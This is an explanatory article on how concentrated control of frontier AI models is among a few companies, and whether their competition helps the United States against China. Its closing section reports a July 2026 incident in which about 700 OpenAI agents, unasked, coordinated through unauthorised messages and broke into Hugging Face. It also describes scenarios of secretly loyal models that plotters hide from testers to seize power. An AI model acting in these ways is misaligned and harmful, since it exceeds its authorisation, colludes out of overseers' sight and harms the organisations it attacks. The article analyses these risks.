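# Control of frontier AI by a few companies, and the case for open competition in the race with China

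## What are frontier models, who builds them, and what is in dispute?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, read contracts, work through physics problems and hold a conversation, whereas older AI programs each did a single job. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, and in late 2026 their closest foreign rivals were Chinese. People disagree about how much power a few private firms should hold through these models, and about whether rivalry among the American firms helps the United States in its contest with China.

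Because the definition is relative, models soon stop counting as frontier models. In one week of November 2026, Anthropic replaced Google at the top of a widely used ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. About a week later, OpenAI released a mid-priced model, GPT-6.2 Sol, that matched the company's previous flagship at roughly 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

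The ranking is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in late October, combining nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science, and a general group for factual knowledge and reasoning. One coding test consists of tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the result. The testers keep the questions or answers private for about 60% of the index, because a developer might otherwise train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident.

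A high score does not mean that a model can do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from everyday work at Epoch AI, a research institute. Two of the models led the institute's own capabilities index, but none of the six met its standard for an employee.

### What it takes to build one

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. At the start of training, these numbers are random. The developer feeds in text, code and images, has the model predict the next piece, measures the error, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this over trillions of pieces. In later rounds, the developer rewards answers and actions that people or automatic checks rate as good.

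Developers train and run models using compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips wired together into clusters. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, put the American share of the world's cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%.

Compute also matters after training. Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how much computation goes into each answer. When Artificial Analysis raised the setting on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from low to maximum, the model's score rose from 35 to 58 and the cost per task rose tenfold. So a company with plenty of chips can get more out of the same model than a company with few.

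Data is the second ingredient. Developers started with text from the public web and have added licensed material, examples they pay experts to write, and practice tasks whose answers a computer can check. They also need researchers who know how to keep a training run of this size from failing. The United States and China depend on each other for talent to some degree. Segal writes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the world's top tier.

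Capital pays for the other inputs to frontier models, and developers attract so much of it because of what the field calls scaling laws. Performance has improved at a fairly predictable rate as developers increased the size of the model, the data and the compute, so a company can spend more with some confidence of getting a better model. Many leaders at the frontier developers expect this to continue, though other researchers doubt it. The money is overwhelmingly private. Segal compares more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet all grew out of public funding, which is largely why they did not raise the question of private control in the way AI does.

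Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on part of the stronger model's ability for much less than it cost to develop. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that many observers credit distillation with much of China's recent progress, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny this.

The United States uses export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, to slow Chinese AI development. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Department of Commerce has also tightened its rules on renting out chips, because data centres elsewhere in Asia had been leasing computing power to Chinese firms that could not buy the hardware.

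### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers pay to send the model requests over the internet and receive answers. The German-language news.at article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only in this way. The arrangement lets the developer set the price, watch for misuse, block some requests and choose its customers.

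Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The two are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and any paying subscriber can use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists it as available only to organisations Anthropic has verified and some of its business customers.

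An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The most capable example in late 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot first sold access to the model in October and released the weights in early November. The model's licence permits use, modification and redistribution, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year.

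Kimi K3.1 Pro is also too large to run on a home computer. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at the common two bytes per parameter. Running a model of this size requires owning or renting powerful hardware, which a great many companies, universities and governments can still do.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can neither recall the copies nor see what people do with them, so it has to take any precautions before release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training data for this reason. By the company's own figures, reported by Metro Libre, the published model solved 81% of the problems in a hard security test, modestly fewer than the 90.5% solved by a version without the restriction.

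Both American and Chinese companies build closed models as well as open-weight ones. The Chinese company Alibaba keeps its newest large model, Qwen4-Max, closed, while the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab publishes the weights of small models that compete with Alibaba's open ones. However, the strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight model is Chinese, which has made open weights part of the argument about China.

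### The developers and their standing in late 2026

The table ranks six developers by their best model's score on the Intelligence Index. The figures for DeepSeek and Zhipu are from late October 2026, and the others are from November.

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | 65 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | 62 |
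| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Neon | closed | 61 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 47 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 32 |
| Zhipu AI | China | GLM-5.3 | open | 32 |

The order among the first three is less firm than it looks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* records Anthropic's 65 at the model's highest effort setting, which costs $26.54 per task. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 scores 62 one setting lower, which leaves the leaders tied, and that the OpenAI and Anthropic models are level on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google had released four models in seven weeks. The last of them scored one point behind OpenAI.

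The companies rank differently on other measures. On the website Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them and vote for the better one. In the last full week of November, Google's models held the top three places in Arena's general ranking, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. These rankings come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The summary cautions that such votes reflect users' preferences and do not measure absolute ability.

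Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, came fourth in the same vote with a model called Muse Wonder. Another American company, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models. Its Grok 4.7 entered Arena's separate list for web development in 29th place.

The highest Chinese model in the general vote was an earlier Moonshot model, at 22nd. But Alibaba's Qwen4-Max ranked ninth for web development, and in October Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result of any model measured on Artificial Analysis's test of command-line work, one of its nine tests. Tencent, Xiaomi and Baidu also train large models. Several of these firms are short of chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it lost access to advanced hardware, and that DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from China's Huawei. The same article estimates that Chinese models might fall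 up to nine months behind, one of several competing estimates.

### The two questions

The present dispute took shape over about sixteen months. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that treated AI as a race for the United States to win. In June 2026 the release of new frontier models ran into delays, and a letter on open-weight models followed that summer. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In November he published a sequel that, according to thezvi in *AI #197*, set out five things that AI legislation should include.

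People disagree about whether a few private companies should control these models. Control includes deciding who may use a model and at what price, which requests it will refuse, when it is released, and who first learns what it can do. Segal observes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, and that they could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a disagreement over taxes or rules.

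Segal also describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while the American military was still using its Claude model in operations in Iran. One can read the episode as a private firm dictating terms to an elected government, or as a government punishing a firm for setting limits. Segal thinks it is still an open question whether firms or the state should govern AI. Some people would leave control with the companies, under ordinary law. Others would give governments a larger say, or spread the models so widely that nobody controls them.

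People disagree about whether competition between these companies serves American national security against China. Supporters argue that rivalry makes each firm build better models sooner and sell them more cheaply, which preserves the American lead, measured as the number of months until Chinese models match what the best American models can do now. They think gatekeepers, release controls and agreed slowdowns all shorten this lead. Skeptics doubt one or more steps of this argument. They may think that the lead depends mainly on chips, that followers copy whatever the leaders produce, or that firms in a hurry neglect safety and security.

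A person's view on concentration does not settle their view on the race with China, though public debate often merges the two questions. Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold a market, an input or a capability. Someone may fear it and also reject the race as dangerous. Someone else may want the United States to win the race and believe that two or three national champions, with government help in getting chips and electricity, are best placed to do so. A third person may favour open competition both as a check on private power and as a way to speed up progress. A supporter of pacing may be glad that there are few leading developers, because three companies can reach an agreement more easily than thirty.

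The market in November 2026 could be described as either competitive or concentrated. Google lost first place on the index to Anthropic, and all three leading developers released new flagship models within ten days, which is vigorous competition by most standards. But the same three companies held the top three places.

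## How concentrated is control over the most capable models?

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. If four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20% of a market, the HHI is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms has one near zero. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same result, which is a little under four in this example.

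Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market split equally among five firms has an HHI of 2,000, which is above that threshold, while one split equally among six has an HHI of 1,667, which is below it. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The increase equals twice the product of the two firms' shares. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points, to 3,400. Companies can rebut the presumption with evidence, and it does not apply to a firm that grew large by selling a better product.

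The agencies set the threshold at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair appointed by President Trump, kept the 2023 guidelines. According to *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025), he reasoned that guidelines work best when they are stable and that rewriting them is slow and expensive.

### What the index shows for AI

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for each stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models, using data up to July 2026. The results vary greatly depending on what he counted.

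| What Akimitsu counted | Period | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | not given | about 490 |
| Use of models on OpenRouter, by provider | July 2026 | largest 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue, by company | 2025 | top three 63% | 1,410 |
| Frontier models released, by country | 2023 | not given | about 2,977 |
| Frontier models released, by country | January to July 2026 | not given | about 5,539 |
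| High-bandwidth memory, by company | 2025 | largest 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by company | 2025 | TSMC 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 2025 | ASML 100% | about 10,000 |

An index of 490 is equivalent to about twenty equally large developers. By this measure, people who worry about an oligopoly in AI models are wrong, and Akimitsu concludes that public debate about concentration focuses on the least concentrated part of the chain.

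The figures by country show the opposite, because nearly all the developers are in the United States or China. But the index's rise from 2,977 to 5,539 is less certain than it looks, because the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the largest group to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The figures for 2025, the last full year, are a safer guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in that year's sample and American organisations released 68, and those two shares alone contribute about 4,040 points to the index. So concentration by country did rise after 2023, but probably by much less than the headline figure suggests.

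The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies. About a dozen providers share its traffic, much of which goes to Chinese open-weight models. But OpenRouter's numbers don't include somebody who uses ChatGPT directly, or a bank with its own Anthropic contract. OpenRouter's customers chose it because they wanted to switch between models, so their spending is probably unusually spread out. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy and a snapshot.

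The cloud figure is also a proxy, because Akimitsu used revenue in place of installed computing capacity, and cloud companies also earn revenue from hosting ordinary websites and databases. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, gave a similar figure for capacity itself, saying that three companies control two-thirds of all cloud compute capacity in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). The HHI stays below 1,800 in Akimitsu's data because the remaining 37% of revenue is spread among many smaller firms. It is unclear how many of those firms could host the training of a frontier model. If only the top three could, the index for that narrower service would be at least 3,333.

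### Why counting releases understates concentration at the top

The developer-level figure of 490 comes from Epoch AI's database, which lists 164 frontier models for 2025 alone and so uses the term much more loosely than "at or near the highest capability reached so far". The figure counts every release equally. A developer whose only release was the best model in the world would have 0.6% of the 2025 total and add less than half a point to the index, while a developer that released ten mediocre models would have ten times that share. Release counts also give a larger share to developers that release models often, such as Google, which released four in seven weeks.

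The merger guidelines let the agencies simply count significant competitors, which suits this situation better. According to the Department of Justice, the count is most useful when there is a gap between those competitors and smaller rivals or when shares are hard to measure, and both are true here. In November 2026, only four points separated the top three developers on the Intelligence Index, and Moonshot AI was another 14 points behind. Three equal competitors would give an HHI of 3,333. Adding Moonshot as a fourth equal would lower it to 2,500, still far above the threshold.

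A model's test score doesn't measure its market share. Many customers want their emails summarised or their invoices sorted, and a model scoring 32 may do that well. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the American security think tank CNAS, treats how much demand "good enough" models will satisfy as one of the big unknowns about the market. It nonetheless finds meaningful concentration among both model developers and their infrastructure suppliers.

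How concentrated control is depends on the task. For routine work there are dozens of suppliers, and no one company can cut a customer off from AI. For tasks that only the very best models can do, there are at most three suppliers, and there may be only one where a developer restricts a capability to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.2. Most fears about concentration concern these hardest tasks, such as finding unknown security holes or speeding up AI research, so the count of three is more relevant to them.

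The HHI also treats each company as independent, but the AI companies are closely tied. Anthropic, which had the top-scoring model in November 2026, has promised hundreds of billions of dollars to a few suppliers, some of which sell competing models. According to Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece, Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing disclosed about $657 billion in infrastructure deals with companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic cannot cancel $498 billion of this, about three quarters, even if it never uses the capacity. The filing also disclosed a net loss of $80.7 billion.

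### Why so few companies reach the top

The most basic cause of concentration is that training is a fixed cost. A developer pays it up front, and the amount is the same whether the model serves a thousand people or a hundred million. Suppose that training costs $2 billion. A developer with 100 million customers needs to recover $20 from each, while one with 5 million needs $400. The larger company can charge less, or charge the same and put the difference into its next model. Frontier models go out of date within months, so developers have to pay for training repeatedly to keep competing.

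The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, whose work Akimitsu describes as the most rigorous on this point, argue that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market towards concentration. Economies of scope arise when one product serves many purposes. The developer of a general-purpose model, for example, can spread the cost of training it over markets that different firms used to serve. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, add that good training data is becoming scarcer and competition for researchers fiercer. Several of them work for a company that sells a service that routes requests among many models, so they have a commercial interest in the case against a few giant ones, but these observations are fairly uncontroversial.

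Money alone does not secure enough chips, because the supply chain depends on very few companies. Akimitsu reports that a single company supplies about 86% of these chips, called AI accelerators. That share alone implies an HHI of at least 7,400. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, packages nearly all accelerators, joining processor and memory into a working unit. Three firms make all of the fast memory. When these suppliers cannot meet demand, the chips tend to go to buyers who can sign for enormous quantities years ahead. A new entrant also needs electricity, and a new American power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two years in 2008.

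Akimitsu uses a rule to work out how much harm concentrated supply of an input can do through its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. Gallium, a metal used in chips that comes almost entirely from China, has a θ close to zero. Even if its price multiplied, the cost of chips would barely change, so the danger is that China stops selling it. Servers, by contrast, make up 60% of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Akimitsu cites, so a 10% rise in server prices makes the data centre about 6% more expensive. Both hardware prices and delays in getting hardware can hold back a developer short of capital.

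Akimitsu is right about the numbers, and he takes all this as evidence that the real concentration lies with the suppliers of physical inputs. But a packaging company has no say over which requests a model refuses, who gets early access to it, or when it comes out. The chip suppliers and the governments that regulate them influence how many companies can build a frontier model, and the companies that do build one decide how people may use it.

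A developer that cannot afford its own data centres rents computing power, mainly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and these companies have also bought stakes in developers. In rough outline, the cloud company invests cash in the developer, which spends much of it renting the investor's machines. The investor gets part of its money back as revenue and keeps the stake. The developer gets computing power it could not otherwise have afforded, but comes to depend on a company that may also be its competitor. In January 2025, FTC staff published a study of how such partnerships affect access to inputs such as computing power. CNAS warns that these circular deals, together with companies' expansion into neighbouring parts of the supply chain, may make concentration worse.

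The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the cloud owners gain almost regardless of which model wins, because every developer needs more computing power and selling it is the quickest way to profit from AI. A former FTC litigator goes further in the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, writing that the largest cloud companies use their stakes to steer the industry's development to suit their infrastructure. But without investors of this size, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have reached the frontier, and Google might now be alone there.

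Finally, large companies already have users. Google can put a new model into its search engine, and Microsoft can put one into office software, on the day it is ready, while a start-up has to win each customer separately. Usage also shows a developer where its model fails, which helps it train the next one. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology companies grew on the open internet, built closed businesses on top of it and are now using that market power to dominate AI. PYMNTS, summarising a piece by Wheeler, lists data, computing power and digital distribution as the things these firms controlled before the AI boom. Quirke and colleagues point out that most people prefer one assistant that does everything, so a small firm with the best model for, say, contract law may find hardly any customers.

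### Natural monopoly and turnover

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water pipes are the usual example, because a second network under the same street would double the cost and deliver the same water. If training a frontier model costs F, producing one answer costs c and customers want Q answers, one firm can serve everybody for F + cQ. Three firms that each train their own model spend a total of 3F + cQ, which is 2F more for the same number of answers.

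More than one company still competes at the frontier, though the formula alone would predict a single one by now. It leaves out several things that help explain the difference. Models are less interchangeable than water. Anthropic led the Intelligence Index while Google led Arena's general vote, so different users had good reason to pick different suppliers. The cost of an answer also varies, because chips are scarce and no single company could get enough of them to serve the whole world. And the advantage gained from training does not last. A water company can use its pipes for fifty years, whereas OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Sol soon matched the company's flagship and was much cheaper.

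The number of frontier developers the market can support depends on whether revenue keeps pace with the cost of training. Each company has to earn enough from its customers, after the cost of running its models, to pay for staying at the frontier. Suppose the industry has $90 billion a year available for this and each company needs $30 billion. The market can then support three companies. If the cost per company doubles and revenue stays the same, it can support only one. In the meantime, investors can cover the difference and keep more companies going than revenue alone would support.

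The lead can pass quickly from one company to another, as it did between Google and Anthropic in November 2026. A company that can lose its lead in weeks has little chance to exploit its customers, because they would go elsewhere.

*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, presents a similar view. It draws on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that firms innovate to reshape their markets, so the number of firms at any moment is a result of past innovation and a poor guide to what comes next. Akimitsu cites a related warning from Carl Shapiro, an economist with no stake in AI, that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers and is not by itself a reliable measure of market power.

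But the November turnover was among three companies that were already at the top. It shows that they compete hard with each other, but it is weak evidence about whether anyone else can join them. The most plausible American newcomer is Meta, fourth in Arena's general vote, which had billions of users and a very profitable advertising business before it trained its first large model. SpaceXAI is also well funded, but its Grok 4.7 started far down Arena's list for web development. Rapid turnover protects well against high prices and complacency, but much less against a small group of companies all making the same choice, such as withholding a capability from the public.

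### What a bust could do

Investors can also stop covering the difference. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman reports that shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become far more expensive. He does not claim to know whether this is the turning point. If it is, one might expect the largest companies to shrink and the market to open to competitors.

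Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, argues that the opposite could happen. He compares AI to the American railroads and warns that a bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The comparison is reasonable as far as instability goes. An interview published by the journalist Derek Thompson describes great crashes in 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s, most of which began with the railroads.

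This could happen in AI because a company that sells only AI needs new investment every year until its revenue covers its costs. If the investment dries up, the company still has to pay for computing power, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of its commitments. Google, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for AI out of their other businesses, and the AI Now Institute notes that they can afford losses for a while. Lenders already distinguish between these two kinds of company to some extent. Common Dreams, relying on the economist Dean Baker, reports that CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, has to pay 16% interest on its long-term debt. A struggling developer would then have models, researchers and customers to sell when very few companies could afford to buy them.

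Competition law might even help the buyer. The failing-firm defence allows an otherwise unlawful merger if the struggling company can show that it would probably collapse without the deal, that reorganising in bankruptcy offers little hope, and that it has looked properly for a less harmful buyer (Mondaq, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The FTC applies this test strictly. In 2026 it pushed a struggling Ohio hospital to look beyond its large local competitor, and the hospital found a buyer from outside the area. FTC leaders warned afterwards that "financial distress is not a blank check" (Legal 500, *US M&A Activity*, 2026). A frontier developer would have a harder time finding such a buyer, because most of the companies rich enough to take on its commitments already sell it computing power, compete with it, or both. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* (2026) that enforcement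 after the fact is too slow for technology markets anyway.

Wheeler's prediction depends on the largest firms coming through the bust in good shape, which is not certain. Common Dreams reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, burned through $9.1 billion of free cash flow for the second quarter in a row. The cloud companies have also built data centres expecting developers to pay what they promised. If Anthropic could not pay, its suppliers would lose some of their biggest orders just as their own shares were falling. They might still buy the company, since that could cost less than losing their best customer, but they would be in a weaker position than the railroad comparison implies.

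*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), takes a view close to Wheeler's. The benefits of earlier booms eventually spread widely, but the paper finds that the conditions for this are missing in AI, whether the boom continues or ends in consolidation. Its main exception is open-weight models, which people could keep using and improving after a crash, even if the companies that paid for them no longer existed. Users would still need computers to run these models, and the surviving cloud companies would own most of those.

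## What could go wrong if a few companies hold them?

People usually worry about concentrated markets because of high prices. With frontier models, they worry more about the companies' power over rivals, customers and governments, and at the extreme over a whole country. Some of these harms could happen with 2026 models, while others depend on much stronger AI.

### A leader that pulls away

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how one developer could leave the rest behind. Cotra points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years. A lead of a few months matters little while humans do most of the research, but it could matter a great deal once AI does. The leader could then use its best model to build a better one, and use that one to build the next.

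If capability, on some measure, doubles every four months and the leader is three months ahead, its model is about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If AI then makes research ten times as fast at both companies and the rival stays three months behind, those three months bring as much progress as thirty did before. The leader's model is now about 180 times as capable. This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a constant gap in time can become a huge gap in capability.

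Cotra also expects people to need AI more and more to protect themselves from other AI, for example to patch security holes, catch fraud or stop drones. If one company's model were vastly better than all others, nothing else could defend against it, and the police and the armed forces would have to rely on that company. The company might also keep the model to itself and use it to design weapons. Cotra thinks these weapons could plausibly threaten the American military.

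For this to happen, AI has to speed up research enormously, and a shortage of chips for experiments must not slow it down again. Competitors have to fail to catch up by copying the leader, hiring its staff or stealing its secrets. The government also has to fail to step in during the months when it still could. Cotra herself says much depends on how fast research accelerates.

One reply is that the leading firms are only months apart. This is good evidence that no company has pulled away so far, but it doesn't answer Cotra's argument that a lead of a few months will matter more later. A better reply is that states can restrain companies by law and, if necessary, by force. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two new models for all users overnight. However, Anthropic had already released those models, and officials would find it harder to act against a model that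 a company used only internally.

Keeping several companies at a similar level would stop any one from pulling far ahead, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work and that nobody could keep the companies level precisely. She prefers requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would have to check compliance with both rules. Under the first rule, Anthropic could use Mythos 5.2 in its own research only if it also sold the model to anyone who wanted it, including people who might use it to break into computers.

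### Governments that depend on their suppliers

Governments can lose bargaining power without such acceleration. A defence ministry that wants the best model has to buy it because it can't build one itself. In February 2026, OpenAI researchers quoted by Segal thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. After buying a model, the ministry trains staff to use it and builds software around it, which makes changing suppliers more expensive every month.

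The US government already relies on frontier AI companies to some extent. In July 2025, Anthropic became the first frontier developer allowed to run its models on classified American networks, according to Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. When the president told federal agencies to drop Claude in February 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, most of them got six months to do so.

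Fried explains that a military might see a supplier's right to suspend service as a threat because contracts use phrases, such as "human in the loop", that someone has to interpret. If the supplier interprets them, its executives may be ruling on a military operation during a crisis. With several suppliers, the same operation might comply with one company's terms and break another's.

A company can exploit this position only if the government has no near-equal substitute, switching would take a long time, and the company is willing to use its leverage. The first condition mostly doesn't hold for the United States, which can choose among three companies with similar models, but it would hold if all three insisted on the same restrictions.

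Some accounts treat the companies as something like states. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, AI executives met heads of government, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held bilateral meetings with many of them. Axios' *New global order* (2026) concluded that the companies are now the equivalent of nation-states, but meetings at a summit are thin evidence for that. Emanuele Rossi of the Politeia Research Foundation gives a more careful account, summarised in IANS's *AI emerges as new factor in Western alliance*. He writes that states keep their political authority, regulatory power and armed forces, yet often neither develop nor own the technology they rely on. Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026) reports that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all warned the leaders against leaving the governance of AI to the companies.

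America's allies are in a weaker position, because their suppliers are foreign as well as private. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes a choice between dependency and weakness. Countries that adopt American or Chinese systems risk data theft, restrictions on service, poor terms of trade and being denied the supplier's best capabilities, while countries that limit their use of these systems fall behind. The June order made the danger of dependency concrete for Europe. Fried quotes an advisory council to the French government, which called the shutdown the arrival of the "kill switch" it had long feared.

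Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country lists its dependencies at each stage of the supply chain, buys from several suppliers, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them. CERRE (2026), a Brussels research centre, adds that private power in AI is more contested than policy debates assume, because the industry outside frontier models is more fragmented. Both points are sound for routine work. But the three strongest developers are all American, so a European ministry that buys from all three is protected against a dispute with one company but still exposed to a US government decision that affects all three.

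### Developers that choose who gets access

A developer of a closed model can also favour some customers over others. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Fried observes that, more generally, the frontier companies give trusted partners early access. A bank that has to wait for such a model cannot yet use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems, and an attacker may find them first.

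Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, since a general release would have helped attackers as well as defenders. The objection is that a private company decided who got access. Those left out have no vote and usually no right of appeal, and the company could some day choose for commercial reasons while citing safety. Pope Leo XIV made a broader objection in a May 2026 encyclical, which Fried discusses, rejecting the assumption that technical power brings a right to govern.

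Favouritism is harder to detect when the developer competes with its own customers. Suppose a start-up charges lawyers $50 a month for an AI assistant and pays the developer $30 for the model, which costs the developer $10 to run. The developer then launches its own assistant for lawyers at $35. If the start-up matches that price, it has $5 left for everything else, while the developer has $25. Economists call this a margin squeeze. The developer could also keep its newest model for its own product for a few months, which would have much the same effect.

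Developers sometimes cut off customers for competitive reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access for Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding tool, at a few days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf could still offer its users models from Google and OpenAI. A customer is seriously harmed only if no other supplier has a good enough model, or if the other suppliers cut it off too. Neither is likely for routine work, but both could happen with the few models that can find unknown security holes.

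Governments may end up deciding who gets access instead. After the June order, the G7 discussed giving American models to states and companies inside a circle of trust, on conditions acceptable to Washington. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that this divides the Western allies into ranks with broad, limited or no access.

### A small group that seizes power

Taking over a country has always required the help of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of people who might refuse. They name three conditions that would make a coup easier: AI systems are openly loyal to one leader,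 AI systems have secret loyalties, or a few people have sole access to the strongest capabilities.

A coup from inside a developer would probably rely on a secretly loyal model. A few executives or engineers would train it to serve them while it appeared to obey the law. Ministries and the armed forces would adopt it because it was the best available. When the group gave the signal, the copies inside the government would start working only for the group. Cotra compares this to a government run by foreign double agents.

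The plotters would need a model so capable that the state trusts it with real authority. They would have to hide from their colleagues and outside testers that they had trained it to be loyal to them, and that loyalty would have to survive later training. The plot would also fail if a rival system were strong enough to expose or resist theirs. Nobody is known to have tried this, and the case for taking it seriously rests mainly on reasoning about future systems.

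An incident in July 2026 provides some indirect evidence. About 700 of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They exchanged thousands of unauthorised messages to plan the attack, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. So large numbers of AI agents can already work together on an attack. But OpenAI had not asked for this attack, and plotters would take a great risk by relying on agents that their own company could not control.

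Employees are currently another safeguard. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme, after its staff protested. A company that has handed most of its work to AI would have fewer people who could notice a plot or refuse to take part.

Some developers have also set up bodies to restrain their own management. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect a majority of its directors, and a non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's commercial company. These arrangements are better than nothing, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days because staff and investors supported him. A board also can't discover a hidden loyalty unless it has experts who know how to look for one.

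### Control by one government

A president or a general could use AI in the same way as a company's executives could. Davidson and his co-authors include heads of state among the people who might attempt a coup. A ruler whose police and army consist largely of obedient machines no longer needs the consent of human officers.

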